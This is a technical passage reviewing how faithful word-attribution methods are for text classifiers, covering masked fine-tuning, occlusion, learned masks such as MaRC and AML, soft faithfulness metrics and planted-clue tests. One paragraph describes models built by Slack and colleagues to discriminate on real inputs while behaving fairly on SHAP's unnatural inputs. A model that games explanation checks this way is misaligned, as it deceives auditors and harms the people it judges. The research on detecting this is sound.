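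The statistical test, called MaSF, comes from computer vision. It first runs the classifier on validation texts with the same random masking and records the largest value that each internal feature reaches in each text. For a new masked text, it calculates how unusual its values are compared with the recorded ones. With thousands of features, some will look unusual by chance, so MaSF combines the results into one p-value per text. Madsen and colleagues then combine these into one p-value for the test set and treat a value below 0.05 as a sign of unfamiliar input.

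Madsen and colleagues ran the test on texts masked according to each attribution as well as at random. This was sensible because masking by attribution removes the highest-scoring words first, which random masking in training rarely does. Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning, and even then some fully masked texts failed. Madsen and colleagues attribute those failures to the small number of fully masked texts in the recorded sample, and point out that the classifiers performed as expected on them. That is plausible, but it means setting aside the test where its result was unwelcome. As they acknowledge, a pass doesn't prove that an input is familiar either, only that the test detected nothing unusual.

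### Which attributions did best?

To score an attribution, Madsen and colleagues mask the top 10 per cent of tokens, recalculate the attribution on the masked text, mask another 10 per cent, and continue until all tokens are masked. They recalculate because a redundant word may become important only after another is masked, as "moving" does once "funny" has gone. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. Higher is better, and a method that does no better than random masking scores 0.

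The table gives scores in per cent for RoBERTa-base. Unlike absolute scores, signed scores distinguish words that support a class from words that oppose it. MNLI is the same kind of task as SNLI.

| Attribution | SST-2 | MNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 40.5 | 21.2 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 18.5 | 9.6 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 16.6 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
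| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Input-times-gradient, signed | −3.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based methods are the most faithful, which they expected because these methods use the masking that the classifier has learned to handle. The conclusion holds when signed and absolute methods are compared separately. But signed integrated gradients beat absolute occlusion on all three of these datasets, so keeping the sign mattered at least as much here as the choice between masking and gradients. Signed methods also have an advantage in this test because they can push the classifier towards the opposite label, which makes it perform worse than it does on fully masked text.

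The comparison also favours occlusion in two other ways. First, beam search directly optimises the damage that masking does, and occlusion measures that damage one token at a time. Second, integrated gradients started from a zero baseline, although the classifier was trained with [MASK]. A fairer test would use [MASK] embeddings as the baseline.

Beam search also needs many runs, up to about 625,000 for a 250-token text with a width of ten. Madsen and colleagues could not use it on their datasets of long texts. Occlusion needs 251 runs for each round of scoring and came close to beam search on most of the other datasets.

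Madsen and colleagues argue that occlusion should work better once a classifier has been fine-tuned on masked input. This is reasonable, but these results don't show that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because the experiment only compares explanations of one kind of classifier. Testing that would require scoring the same attributions on an ordinary classifier, but they consider the score invalid there.

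### A condition on training

In August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turned this reasoning into a definition. The paper comes from the company Guide Labs, and Andreas Madsen is one of its authors. It calls an attribution faithful, relative to a set of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
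- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Occlusion on an ordinary classifier therefore doesn't meet the definition of validity, even if its scores accurately describe the classifier's outputs. Masked fine-tuning meets the definition for masked tokens, and Guide Labs extends the idea to pretraining.

An attribution can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the classifier in the invented review example had been trained on masked texts and still gave the same probabilities. Its occlusion scores for "funny" and "moving" predict a total fall of 0.05 if both words are removed, but the actual fall is 0.73. The interventions are valid, but the scores fail on agreement for the pair, because masked training can make the classifier's outputs meaningful without solving the problem of redundant words.

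The validity condition is useful because a reader can check it against the training recipe, which is much easier than checking whether an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning. However, the condition doesn't specify how much exposure to masked input is enough. BERT's pretraining included [MASK] at a low rate and for a different task, and it is unclear whether that should count for a classifier later trained only on whole reviews. Even a classifier trained on masked input may still behave badly on combinations of gaps that were rare in training.

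The condition is harder to meet for soft masks. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Madsen and colleagues trained their classifiers on blended embeddings, so their remedies cover only hard masks. A classifier meant for MaRC or Attributive Masking Learning would presumably need training on random blends made with the same baseline as the explanation.

### Explaining a classifier that already exists

The main limit of masked training is that, like RTP, it produces a new classifier, so it can't explain decisions an existing one has already made. Madsen and colleagues accept that developers must plan for explanations before deployment. Their method also needs a model that already uses [MASK] in some way, as BERT and the Nucleotide Transformer do. They expect it to be harder to apply to models that generate text from left to right.

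A cheaper option is to leave the classifier frozen and correct its outputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* measures the problem as a shift in how often the classifier predicts each class:

bias = Σ q(c) log(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of whole inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked inputs that it assigns to c. The bias is 0 if masking doesn't change the shares. With two classes, it is 0.37 if masking changes the shares from 50 and 50 per cent to 90 and 10.

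The correction, called MCal, multiplies the classifier's raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It learns these numbers from pairs of whole and masked inputs, with the classifier's prediction on the whole input as the target. With two classes, there are only six numbers to learn, and the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The severity of the bias depends on how much of the input is masked, so the paper recommends a separate correction for each masking rate.

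MCal often matched or beat retraining on medical images, tables and questions, although retraining did better on the brain scans. The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and replaced words with a placeholder. These results are good evidence that some of the bias is a simple skew in the outputs, which can be fixed without a new classifier.

But the measure depends only on the overall share of predictions in each class. A classifier that ignored a masked text and guessed classes at their usual rates would have a bias of 0, even though its answers would be useless for attribution. MCal also can't recover a distinction that the raw scores have lost. The paper does report better LIME and SHAP explanations after correction, as measured by sufficiency on the brain scans. This result is more relevant than the bias score, but it covers only one dataset.

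### The case for strange inputs

Some researchers argue that inputs need not look natural. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat a model as a system whose inputs cause its output. In their view, the way to find out what an input does is to set it to a value and leave the others alone, even if the resulting combination never occurs in the world. They treat how the features depend on one another in the world as a separate question.

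Their main example has two features that always have the same value, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. It translates easily into words. Suppose half of all reviews contain both "superb" and "masterpiece", the other half contain neither, and the classifier outputs 1 if it sees "superb" and 0 otherwise. For a review with both words, there are two ways to fill the gaps:

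| How to fill the gap left by "superb" | Output with only "masterpiece" known | Shapley value of "masterpiece" |
|---|---|---|
| Only as it occurs in reviews with "masterpiece" | 1 | 0.25 |
| As it occurs across all reviews | 0.5 | 0 |

When no words are known, the average output is 0.5. The first method uses only natural texts, so knowing "masterpiece" raises the output to 1, and the word gets credit although the classifier never uses it. The second method includes reviews with "masterpiece" but without "superb", even though no such reviews exist, and correctly gives "masterpiece" no credit.

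Masked training can also change which words the classifier uses. In this example, when a random mask hides "superb", the best remaining clue is "masterpiece", so training rewards the classifier for using it. The retrained classifier may then depend on a word that the original did not use. An explanation that attributes the prediction to "masterpiece" would then be accurate only for the retrained classifier.

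Janzing and colleagues' argument gives less support to using [MASK], padding or zero vectors. Their method fills gaps with values that features really take, though in unusual combinations, while a fixed baseline may not have appeared in the classifier's training data for the task. Their view still implies that the response to such a baseline is a fact about the function the classifier computes, and Hase and colleagues concede this for a single trained classifier.

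*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that unnatural combinations of feature values force a model to extrapolate, and that its behaviour on them can be a poor guide to its behaviour on real data. The strongest evidence for this comes from models that Slack and colleagues built in 2020 to deceive explanation methods. These models discriminate on a protected feature when the input is real but behave differently on the unnatural inputs that a version of SHAP creates, so the explanation makes them look fair. The explanation accurately describes how the model responds to the unnatural inputs, but the model's decisions about people are all based on real ones.

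*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between the two ways of filling gaps depends on the application. The same reasoning applies to masks. A developer looking for inputs that break a spam filter needs to know how it responds to strange text, and can test this without retraining it. Someone asking why the filter blocked an ordinary email needs to know what the words in that email contributed, and the filter's response to 237 [MASK] tokens shows this only if the filter treats [MASK] as missing information.

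## Which approach scores better, and what do the scores measure?

Learned masks beat most other methods, but not all, in comparisons run by their own developers. The table combines results from Brinner and Zarrieß for MaRC, which fits a mask to each text, and from Barkan and colleagues for Attributive Masking Learning (AML), which trains an explainer. DecompX, one of the methods compared with AML, splits each token's vector into separate contributions and tracks them through the layers. Word agreement is the F1 score against the words annotators marked.

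| Classifier and texts | Method | Word agreement | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, long film reviews | MaRC | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| | Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| | LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| | Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.015 or less | 0.728 |
| RoBERTa, film-review sentences (SST-2) | AML, tuned on each text | – | 0.006 | 0.576 |
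| | AML, untuned | – | 0.236 | 0.235 |
| | LIME | – | 0.050 | 0.356 |
| | Integrated gradients | – | 0.116 | 0.360 |
| | DecompX | – | 0.086 | 0.393 |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews (IMDB) | AML, tuned on each text | – | −0.017 | 0.787 |
| | AML, untuned | – | 0.057 | 0.518 |
| | LIME | – | 0.121 | 0.044 |
| | Integrated gradients | – | 0.037 | 0.438 |
| | DecompX | – | −0.016 | 0.544 |

Only Shapley sampling beats MaRC on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Occlusion is ahead of MaRC by 0.006 on sufficiency, and integrated gradients is ahead by 0.010 on comprehensiveness, but gaps this small mean little without repeated runs. MaRC has a clearer lead in finding whole passages. Its span agreement with annotators is 0.163, compared with 0.125 for the runner-up, occlusion.

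AML's rank depends on whether it is tuned. The tuned version has the best scores in both RoBERTa comparisons. On SST-2, the untuned version ranks seventh of twelve methods for comprehensiveness and tenth for sufficiency, but on IMDB it ranks third of eleven for comprehensiveness. For a BERT classifier on SST-2, tuned AML had a comprehensiveness of 0.467, lower than the 0.517 reached by a beam search for the best-scoring ranking.

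Barkan and colleagues also asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral to produce their own word rankings. On SST-2, Llama's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.069, below the untuned explainer's 0.091 and the tuned one's 0.135. But on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, it scored 0.091, above the untuned explainer's 0.076. The language models often listed words not in the text, which may explain why they did no better.

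### Different yardsticks

The BERT and RoBERTa figures use different definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß average over 19 cut-offs, from 5 to 95 per cent of the words, while AML's figures for these two metrics use only the top 20 per cent. If removing words in ranked order had no effect until more than half were gone, and then lowered the probability by 0.5, comprehensiveness would be 0.24 on the first definition and 0 on the second. The matching scores of 0.518 for MaRC and untuned AML on IMDB are therefore a coincidence and don't show that the two methods perform equally well.

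The F1 score for word agreement barely separates good methods from useless ones in this dataset. Annotators marked 31.4 per cent of the words on average, so highlighting the entire review would give a precision of about 0.314, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.48 (somewhat less when averaged review by review). MaRC's F1 score was 0.473. Average precision, which measures how well a method ranks the words, is more informative. A random ranking would score roughly 0.31, while MaRC scored 0.469, occlusion 0.448 and integrated gradients 0.381.

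How a method combines the numbers in an embedding can affect its score more than the choice of method does. Integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.528 when Brinner and Zarrieß added up the 768 numbers for each token, but only 0.274 when they took the norm. The sum keeps the sign, and keeping the sign also helped in Madsen and colleagues' tests.

### Unequal computation

Shapley sampling used much more computation than the other methods. Brinner and Zarrieß revealed each review's tokens one by one in 25 random orders. Reviews in this dataset average about 835 tokens, by Atanasova and colleagues' count, so this took roughly 21,000 model runs per review. MaRC needed hundreds of forward and backward passes, and LIME used only 50 runs.

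Fifty runs are very few for fitting a linear model with hundreds of coefficients. The original LIME paper used 5,000, and Hase and colleagues used about 1,000. Brinner and Zarrieß made the task easier by hiding four neighbouring tokens at a time, and LIME still scored within 0.022 of MaRC on comprehensiveness. With more runs, LIME might have scored higher than MaRC.

The settings chosen for LIME and occlusion also favoured agreement with annotated passages. Occlusion, for example, hid five tokens at a time because this made its highlights smoother. That helped occlusion on span agreement, where MaRC still scored higher, but it may have lowered its comprehensiveness score. The results are fair evidence that MaRC is better at finding annotated passages, but weak evidence about which method is more faithful.

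### How much of the win is built in?

Subtracting the sufficiency score from the comprehensiveness score removes the prediction on the full text:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(r alone) − p(x without r)

MaRC's loss contains −log p(kept text) + log p(complement). Apart from the logarithms and the soft mask, this is the same comparison the evaluation makes, with the opposite sign, so training pushes the two scores toward better values. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that AML's two objectives "bear resemblance to faithfulness metrics". Integrated gradients and attention weights have no such objective.

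AML's developers go further. They choose the loss weights separately for each measure, and then for each test text they keep the map that scores best on that measure.

A made-up case shows how much this last step could add. Suppose a method produces 37 independent maps of a text, about the number of tuning steps estimated earlier, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the 37 would score about 0.56 on average, even though the same procedure produced them all. Successive maps in AML resemble one another, so selection probably adds less than this, and the training itself also improves the maps. A fairer comparison would run LIME with 37 random seeds and keep its best map too.

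The untuned explainer gives cleaner evidence because it produces its mask without access to the score on the test text. It ranks third on IMDB comprehensiveness, which is a success for a method that needs only one forward pass. On SST-2, however, most of AML's lead comes from tuning and selection.

Shapley sampling also resembles the metrics, since it measures how the output changes as tokens are added or removed. Brinner and Zarrieß call its win unsurprising for this reason. But Shapley sampling doesn't choose its ranking to score well on the metrics, so its advantage is less direct than that of a method trained on nearly the same objective. If the resemblance makes Shapley sampling's win less impressive, it should also make MaRC's wins over gradient methods less impressive.

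### The case for optimising the score

Optimizing a method for a measure is reasonable when the measure matches what the user needs. If a moderator wants the few words whose removal would reverse a decision, the best method is the one that finds those words, and there is little reason to prefer one that finds them without being optimized to do so. Barkan and colleagues present AML's ability to adapt to a chosen measure as a strength.

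*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious version of this argument. Nobody has the true explanation of a prediction, so the paper proposes deriving a substitute from the metrics. Four of its ten metrics test whether the summed scores of the removed tokens correlate with the change in output. The other six remove or add tokens in order of importance. The paper proves that if a list of scores is optimal on the first kind of metric for every collection of token sets, it is also optimal on the second kind.

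The proof assumes that such a list exists, and four words are enough to make that assumption fail. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if it sees "superb" or "excellent" and also "film" or "movie", and a review contains all four. Removing "superb" and "excellent" changes the output, as does removing "film" and "movie". Removing one word from each pair changes nothing. The scores would therefore have to satisfy two conditions:

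- "superb" + "excellent" > "superb" + "film"
- "film" + "movie" > "excellent" + "movie"

The two left sides together contain each of the four words once, and so do the two right sides. If both conditions held, the sum of the four scores would be greater than itself, so no list of scores can meet both. Redundancy of this kind is common in reviews, so choosing a metric still means deciding what the explanation is for.

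The experiments in *DeepFaith* are also circular. Guo and colleagues collect explanations from existing methods, discard any that fall below a threshold on one of the ten metrics, and train an explainer on the rest. A second loss directly optimises the correlation between scores and output changes. They then rank the explainer against the existing methods on the same ten metrics.

For a transformer on IMDB, its average rank was 2.1, and the next best method, occlusion, had 3.6. On AG News, a set of news articles, the two tied at 2.7. LIME had only ten samples per text in these tests. All ten metrics alter the input and record how the same classifier responds, so they are not independent, and a quirk in that response can affect every one.

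Direct optimisation is therefore defensible if a high comprehensiveness score is taken to show only that the method found words whose removal strongly affects this classifier, given how the missing words were replaced. The score doesn't show that the classifier relied on those words in the unmasked text, because the search may have found a masked input that the classifier handles badly.

### What would count as independent evidence?

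The simplest check is to score a method on something it did not train or select on. MaRC trains with padding as its baseline, and its evaluation also replaces words with padding. Scoring the same rankings with [MASK], deletion and words from a language model would show whether MaRC's lead depends on padding. AML could select the map with the best comprehensiveness and report that map's sufficiency. Another check would use a classifier trained on masked texts, so that the result is less likely to depend on an unusual response to missing words.

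Barkan and colleagues ran one test on a measure that AML had not optimised. They trained and tuned the explainer for comprehensiveness, averaged over several cut-offs, then compared its top 25 tokens with human annotations of film reviews. Its F1 score was 0.118 with tuning and 0.110 without. DecompX scored 0.102, and a variant of integrated gradients that moves one word at a time along the path scored 0.094. This is some evidence that AML finds more than quirks, which would be unlikely to match the words people underline. But the gaps are small, and agreement with human annotations measures plausibility.

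Atanasova and colleagues devised three checks that need neither annotations nor the removal of tokens:

- **Confidence:** a simple regression tries to predict how confident the classifier is from the gap between its scores for the predicted class and its scores for the others.
- **Consistency across models:** they train the same architecture from several random seeds, add versions with random weights, and test whether models with similar internal activations on a text also get similar scores for it.
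- **Consistency across texts:** the same comparison, with pairs of texts and one model.

These checks are imperfect too, because two models can have similar average activations and still use different words, and a method's scores can be consistent but wrong. Still, MaRC's and AML's losses don't directly reward any of the three, so a good result would add information that another comprehensiveness score would not. The 2020 study predates both methods, and nobody seems to have run the checks on them.

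### Scores that use the whole mask

The usual scores also ignore the size of a soft mask's values and use only their ranking. A mask that gives its top two words 0.9 and 0.6 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.89. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft versions of these scores that use the values themselves.

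Their method treats a token's score, a, as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each number in the token's embedding with probability a and sets the rest to zero. With a score of 0.7, it keeps about 538 of 768 numbers. To measure comprehensiveness, it keeps each number with probability 1 − a. Setting some numbers to zero changes the embedding's direction, so layer normalisation doesn't cancel the effect, as it would if the whole embedding were multiplied by 0.7.

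Write D for the fall in the predicted class's probability, counted as zero if the probability rises. The two scores then simplify to:

Soft-NS = 1 − D(text that keeps the important parts) / D(all zeros)

Soft-NC = D(text that loses the important parts) / D(all zeros)

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both. Suppose the probability is 0.94 on the full text and 0.50 on a text of zero vectors, a fall of 0.44. If it is 0.83 when the important parts remain, Soft-NS is 1 − 0.11/0.44 = 0.75. If it is 0.72 when they are missing, Soft-NC is 0.22/0.44 = 0.50.

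Dividing by the change in output that an empty text causes makes different classifiers easier to compare. But if a classifier stays confident without any input, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become very large. A Soft-NC above 1 means that partly damaging the text changed the output more than removing it entirely.

Zhao and Aletras tested the scores by counting how often a real attribution scored better than random numbers. It did so in 52.9 per cent of cases with Soft-NC, compared with 39.4 per cent with the ordinary version, and in 46.2 per cent with Soft-NS, compared with 34.9 per cent. The soft scores are better on this test, but all these rates are poor. A coin toss would reach 50 per cent, although ties count as failures and may explain some of the shortfall.

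### Keeping more tokens raises the score

*Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026), first posted in January, identified a flaw in these scores that could also make random numbers look good. When a token's attribution score is used as the probability of keeping it, a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more of the text, which usually brings the prediction closer to the original, whichever tokens remain. The same method also removes more text in the comprehensiveness test, so it gains there too.

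Their version applies the scores to large language models, following *ReAGent* (2024), and measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It also keeps or zeroes each embedding as a whole, so every random draw is a hard mask. The test therefore loses the main protection against unfamiliar inputs that Zhao and Aletras wanted from soft masks.

The table shows the uncorrected sufficiency scores for Llama on IMDB. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention weights. Value zeroing blanks out a token inside the attention layers and measures the effect.

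| Scores | Tokens kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input-times-gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

The number of kept tokens explains most of the ranking. Random scores come second, well ahead of every gradient method, because they keep about four times as much text. This effect is a serious problem for soft masks, whose average values depend on the weight of the size penalty. The masks in the DNA study had an average value of 0.73 and would have a large advantage over sparse ones.

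The correction gives every method the same budget. Huang and Chan raise each score to a power α and choose α so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5. To lower the average to 0.3, the exponent α must be about 2.74, which turns the scores into 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002 without changing their order. Repeating this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the resulting curve gives the corrected scores, called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

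The correction works less well for methods that give many tokens a score of exactly zero. Those scores stay at zero for any positive α, so a method that gives zero to 80 per cent of the tokens can't reach a target above 0.2. The power also changes the spacing between scores, which the soft versions were supposed to use.

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) instead divides each result by the result for random scores, so anything above 1 is better than random. This ratio has the same flaw if the random scores have a different average than the method's scores. Shuffling the method's own scores among the tokens would avoid the flaw, because the values stay the same and only their positions change. Neither the MaRC nor the AML comparison includes a random baseline.

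### Recomputed or fixed attention

Random scores did well even with equal budgets. Under the dynamic protocol, the model recomputes its attention when a token is removed, as it normally does, so the remaining tokens receive different weights. Under the fixed protocol, Huang and Chan save the attention weights from the original text and reuse them on the altered text, so only the content that the tokens contribute can change. The table gives π-Soft-NS for Llama, averaged over five datasets.

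| Scores | Dynamic attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 0.566 |
| Random | 0.379 | 0.482 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.584 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.571 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.329 | 0.582 |
| Attention weights | 0.278 | 0.569 |

(DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input.) Grad-ELLM ranks first and random scores second with dynamic attention, but with fixed attention random scores come last and Grad-ELLM falls to seventh of the nine methods that Huang and Chan tested this way. For Mistral, random scores have the best π-Soft-NC with dynamic attention, at 0.548 compared with 0.491 for Grad-ELLM, but Grad-ELLM has the best with fixed attention.

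Neither protocol is clearly right. Dynamic attention shows how the model processes the damaged text, including any disruption from the zero vectors. Fixed attention removes some of that disruption, but it also leaves out a word's effect on where the model attends. If "not" matters partly because it draws attention away from "good", the fixed protocol underestimates its importance. Fixing attention also puts the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

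The area under the curve weights small and large budgets equally, but people mostly use attributions to pick out a few words. At small budgets, most of the input is zero vectors, and the damage they do could hide the difference between good and bad choices of words. A high area could then come mainly from scores on nearly complete texts.

Huang and Chan did not test learned masks. Evaluating MaRC or AML with the soft scores would be more circular than with the hard scores, because both methods train on partly weakened embeddings and the soft scores would test them on similar inputs.

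### Planting the answer

A test with a known answer avoids much of this dispute. The researcher adds an artificial clue to the training data, confirms that the classifier uses it, and checks whether the attribution ranks it first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) developed such a protocol for text classifiers, using partly synthetic data and clues that can span several tokens. It compared many configurations of four popular attribution methods and found that some configurations dismissed in earlier work could beat the recommended ones.

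*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports that the L2 norm of the gradient was the most faithful method for finding these clues for BERT. But gradient norms do badly on tests that remove words. Their comprehensiveness was 0.287 in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, about half of MaRC's, and they scored far below signed occlusion in Madsen and colleagues' tests.

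The two results are compatible. A norm measures how sensitive the classifier is to a token, but not which class the token supports. Sensitivity is enough to find a planted clue, because the clue always matters to the prediction. The missing class information is a disadvantage in a removal test that rewards separating words for the class from words against it. A method with a low comprehensiveness score may therefore still identify the reason for a prediction.

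Most tests of learned masks against known answers use simpler problems. DiffMask succeeded on the digit-counting task, and Scrambler networks often did best at finding overlapping signals in RNA. But masks trained jointly with their predictor often missed the deciding feature in the tests with eleven numbers. These results show that learned masks can recover a known answer when one-at-a-time methods fail, but that whether they do depends partly on how they are trained.

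No comparable result exists for MaRC or AML on a transformer that classifies text. A useful experiment would plant three kinds of clue in film reviews: one rare word that decides the label, a pair of words that decides it only when both appear, and a pair in which either word is enough. All the methods would explain the same classifier with the same number of model runs. The second and third kinds of clue would test how the methods handle the interactions that occlusion gets wrong.

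AML would also need a version in which the clue is common in the classifier's training data but almost absent from the texts used to train the explainer. If the untuned explainer missed the clue and tuning recovered it, that would be good evidence that tuning can identify words the classifier relies on, and not just improve the score. For MaRC, the main measure should be how often the planted word ranks first, because the method is designed to spread weight to neighbouring words and would probably highlight some of them too.
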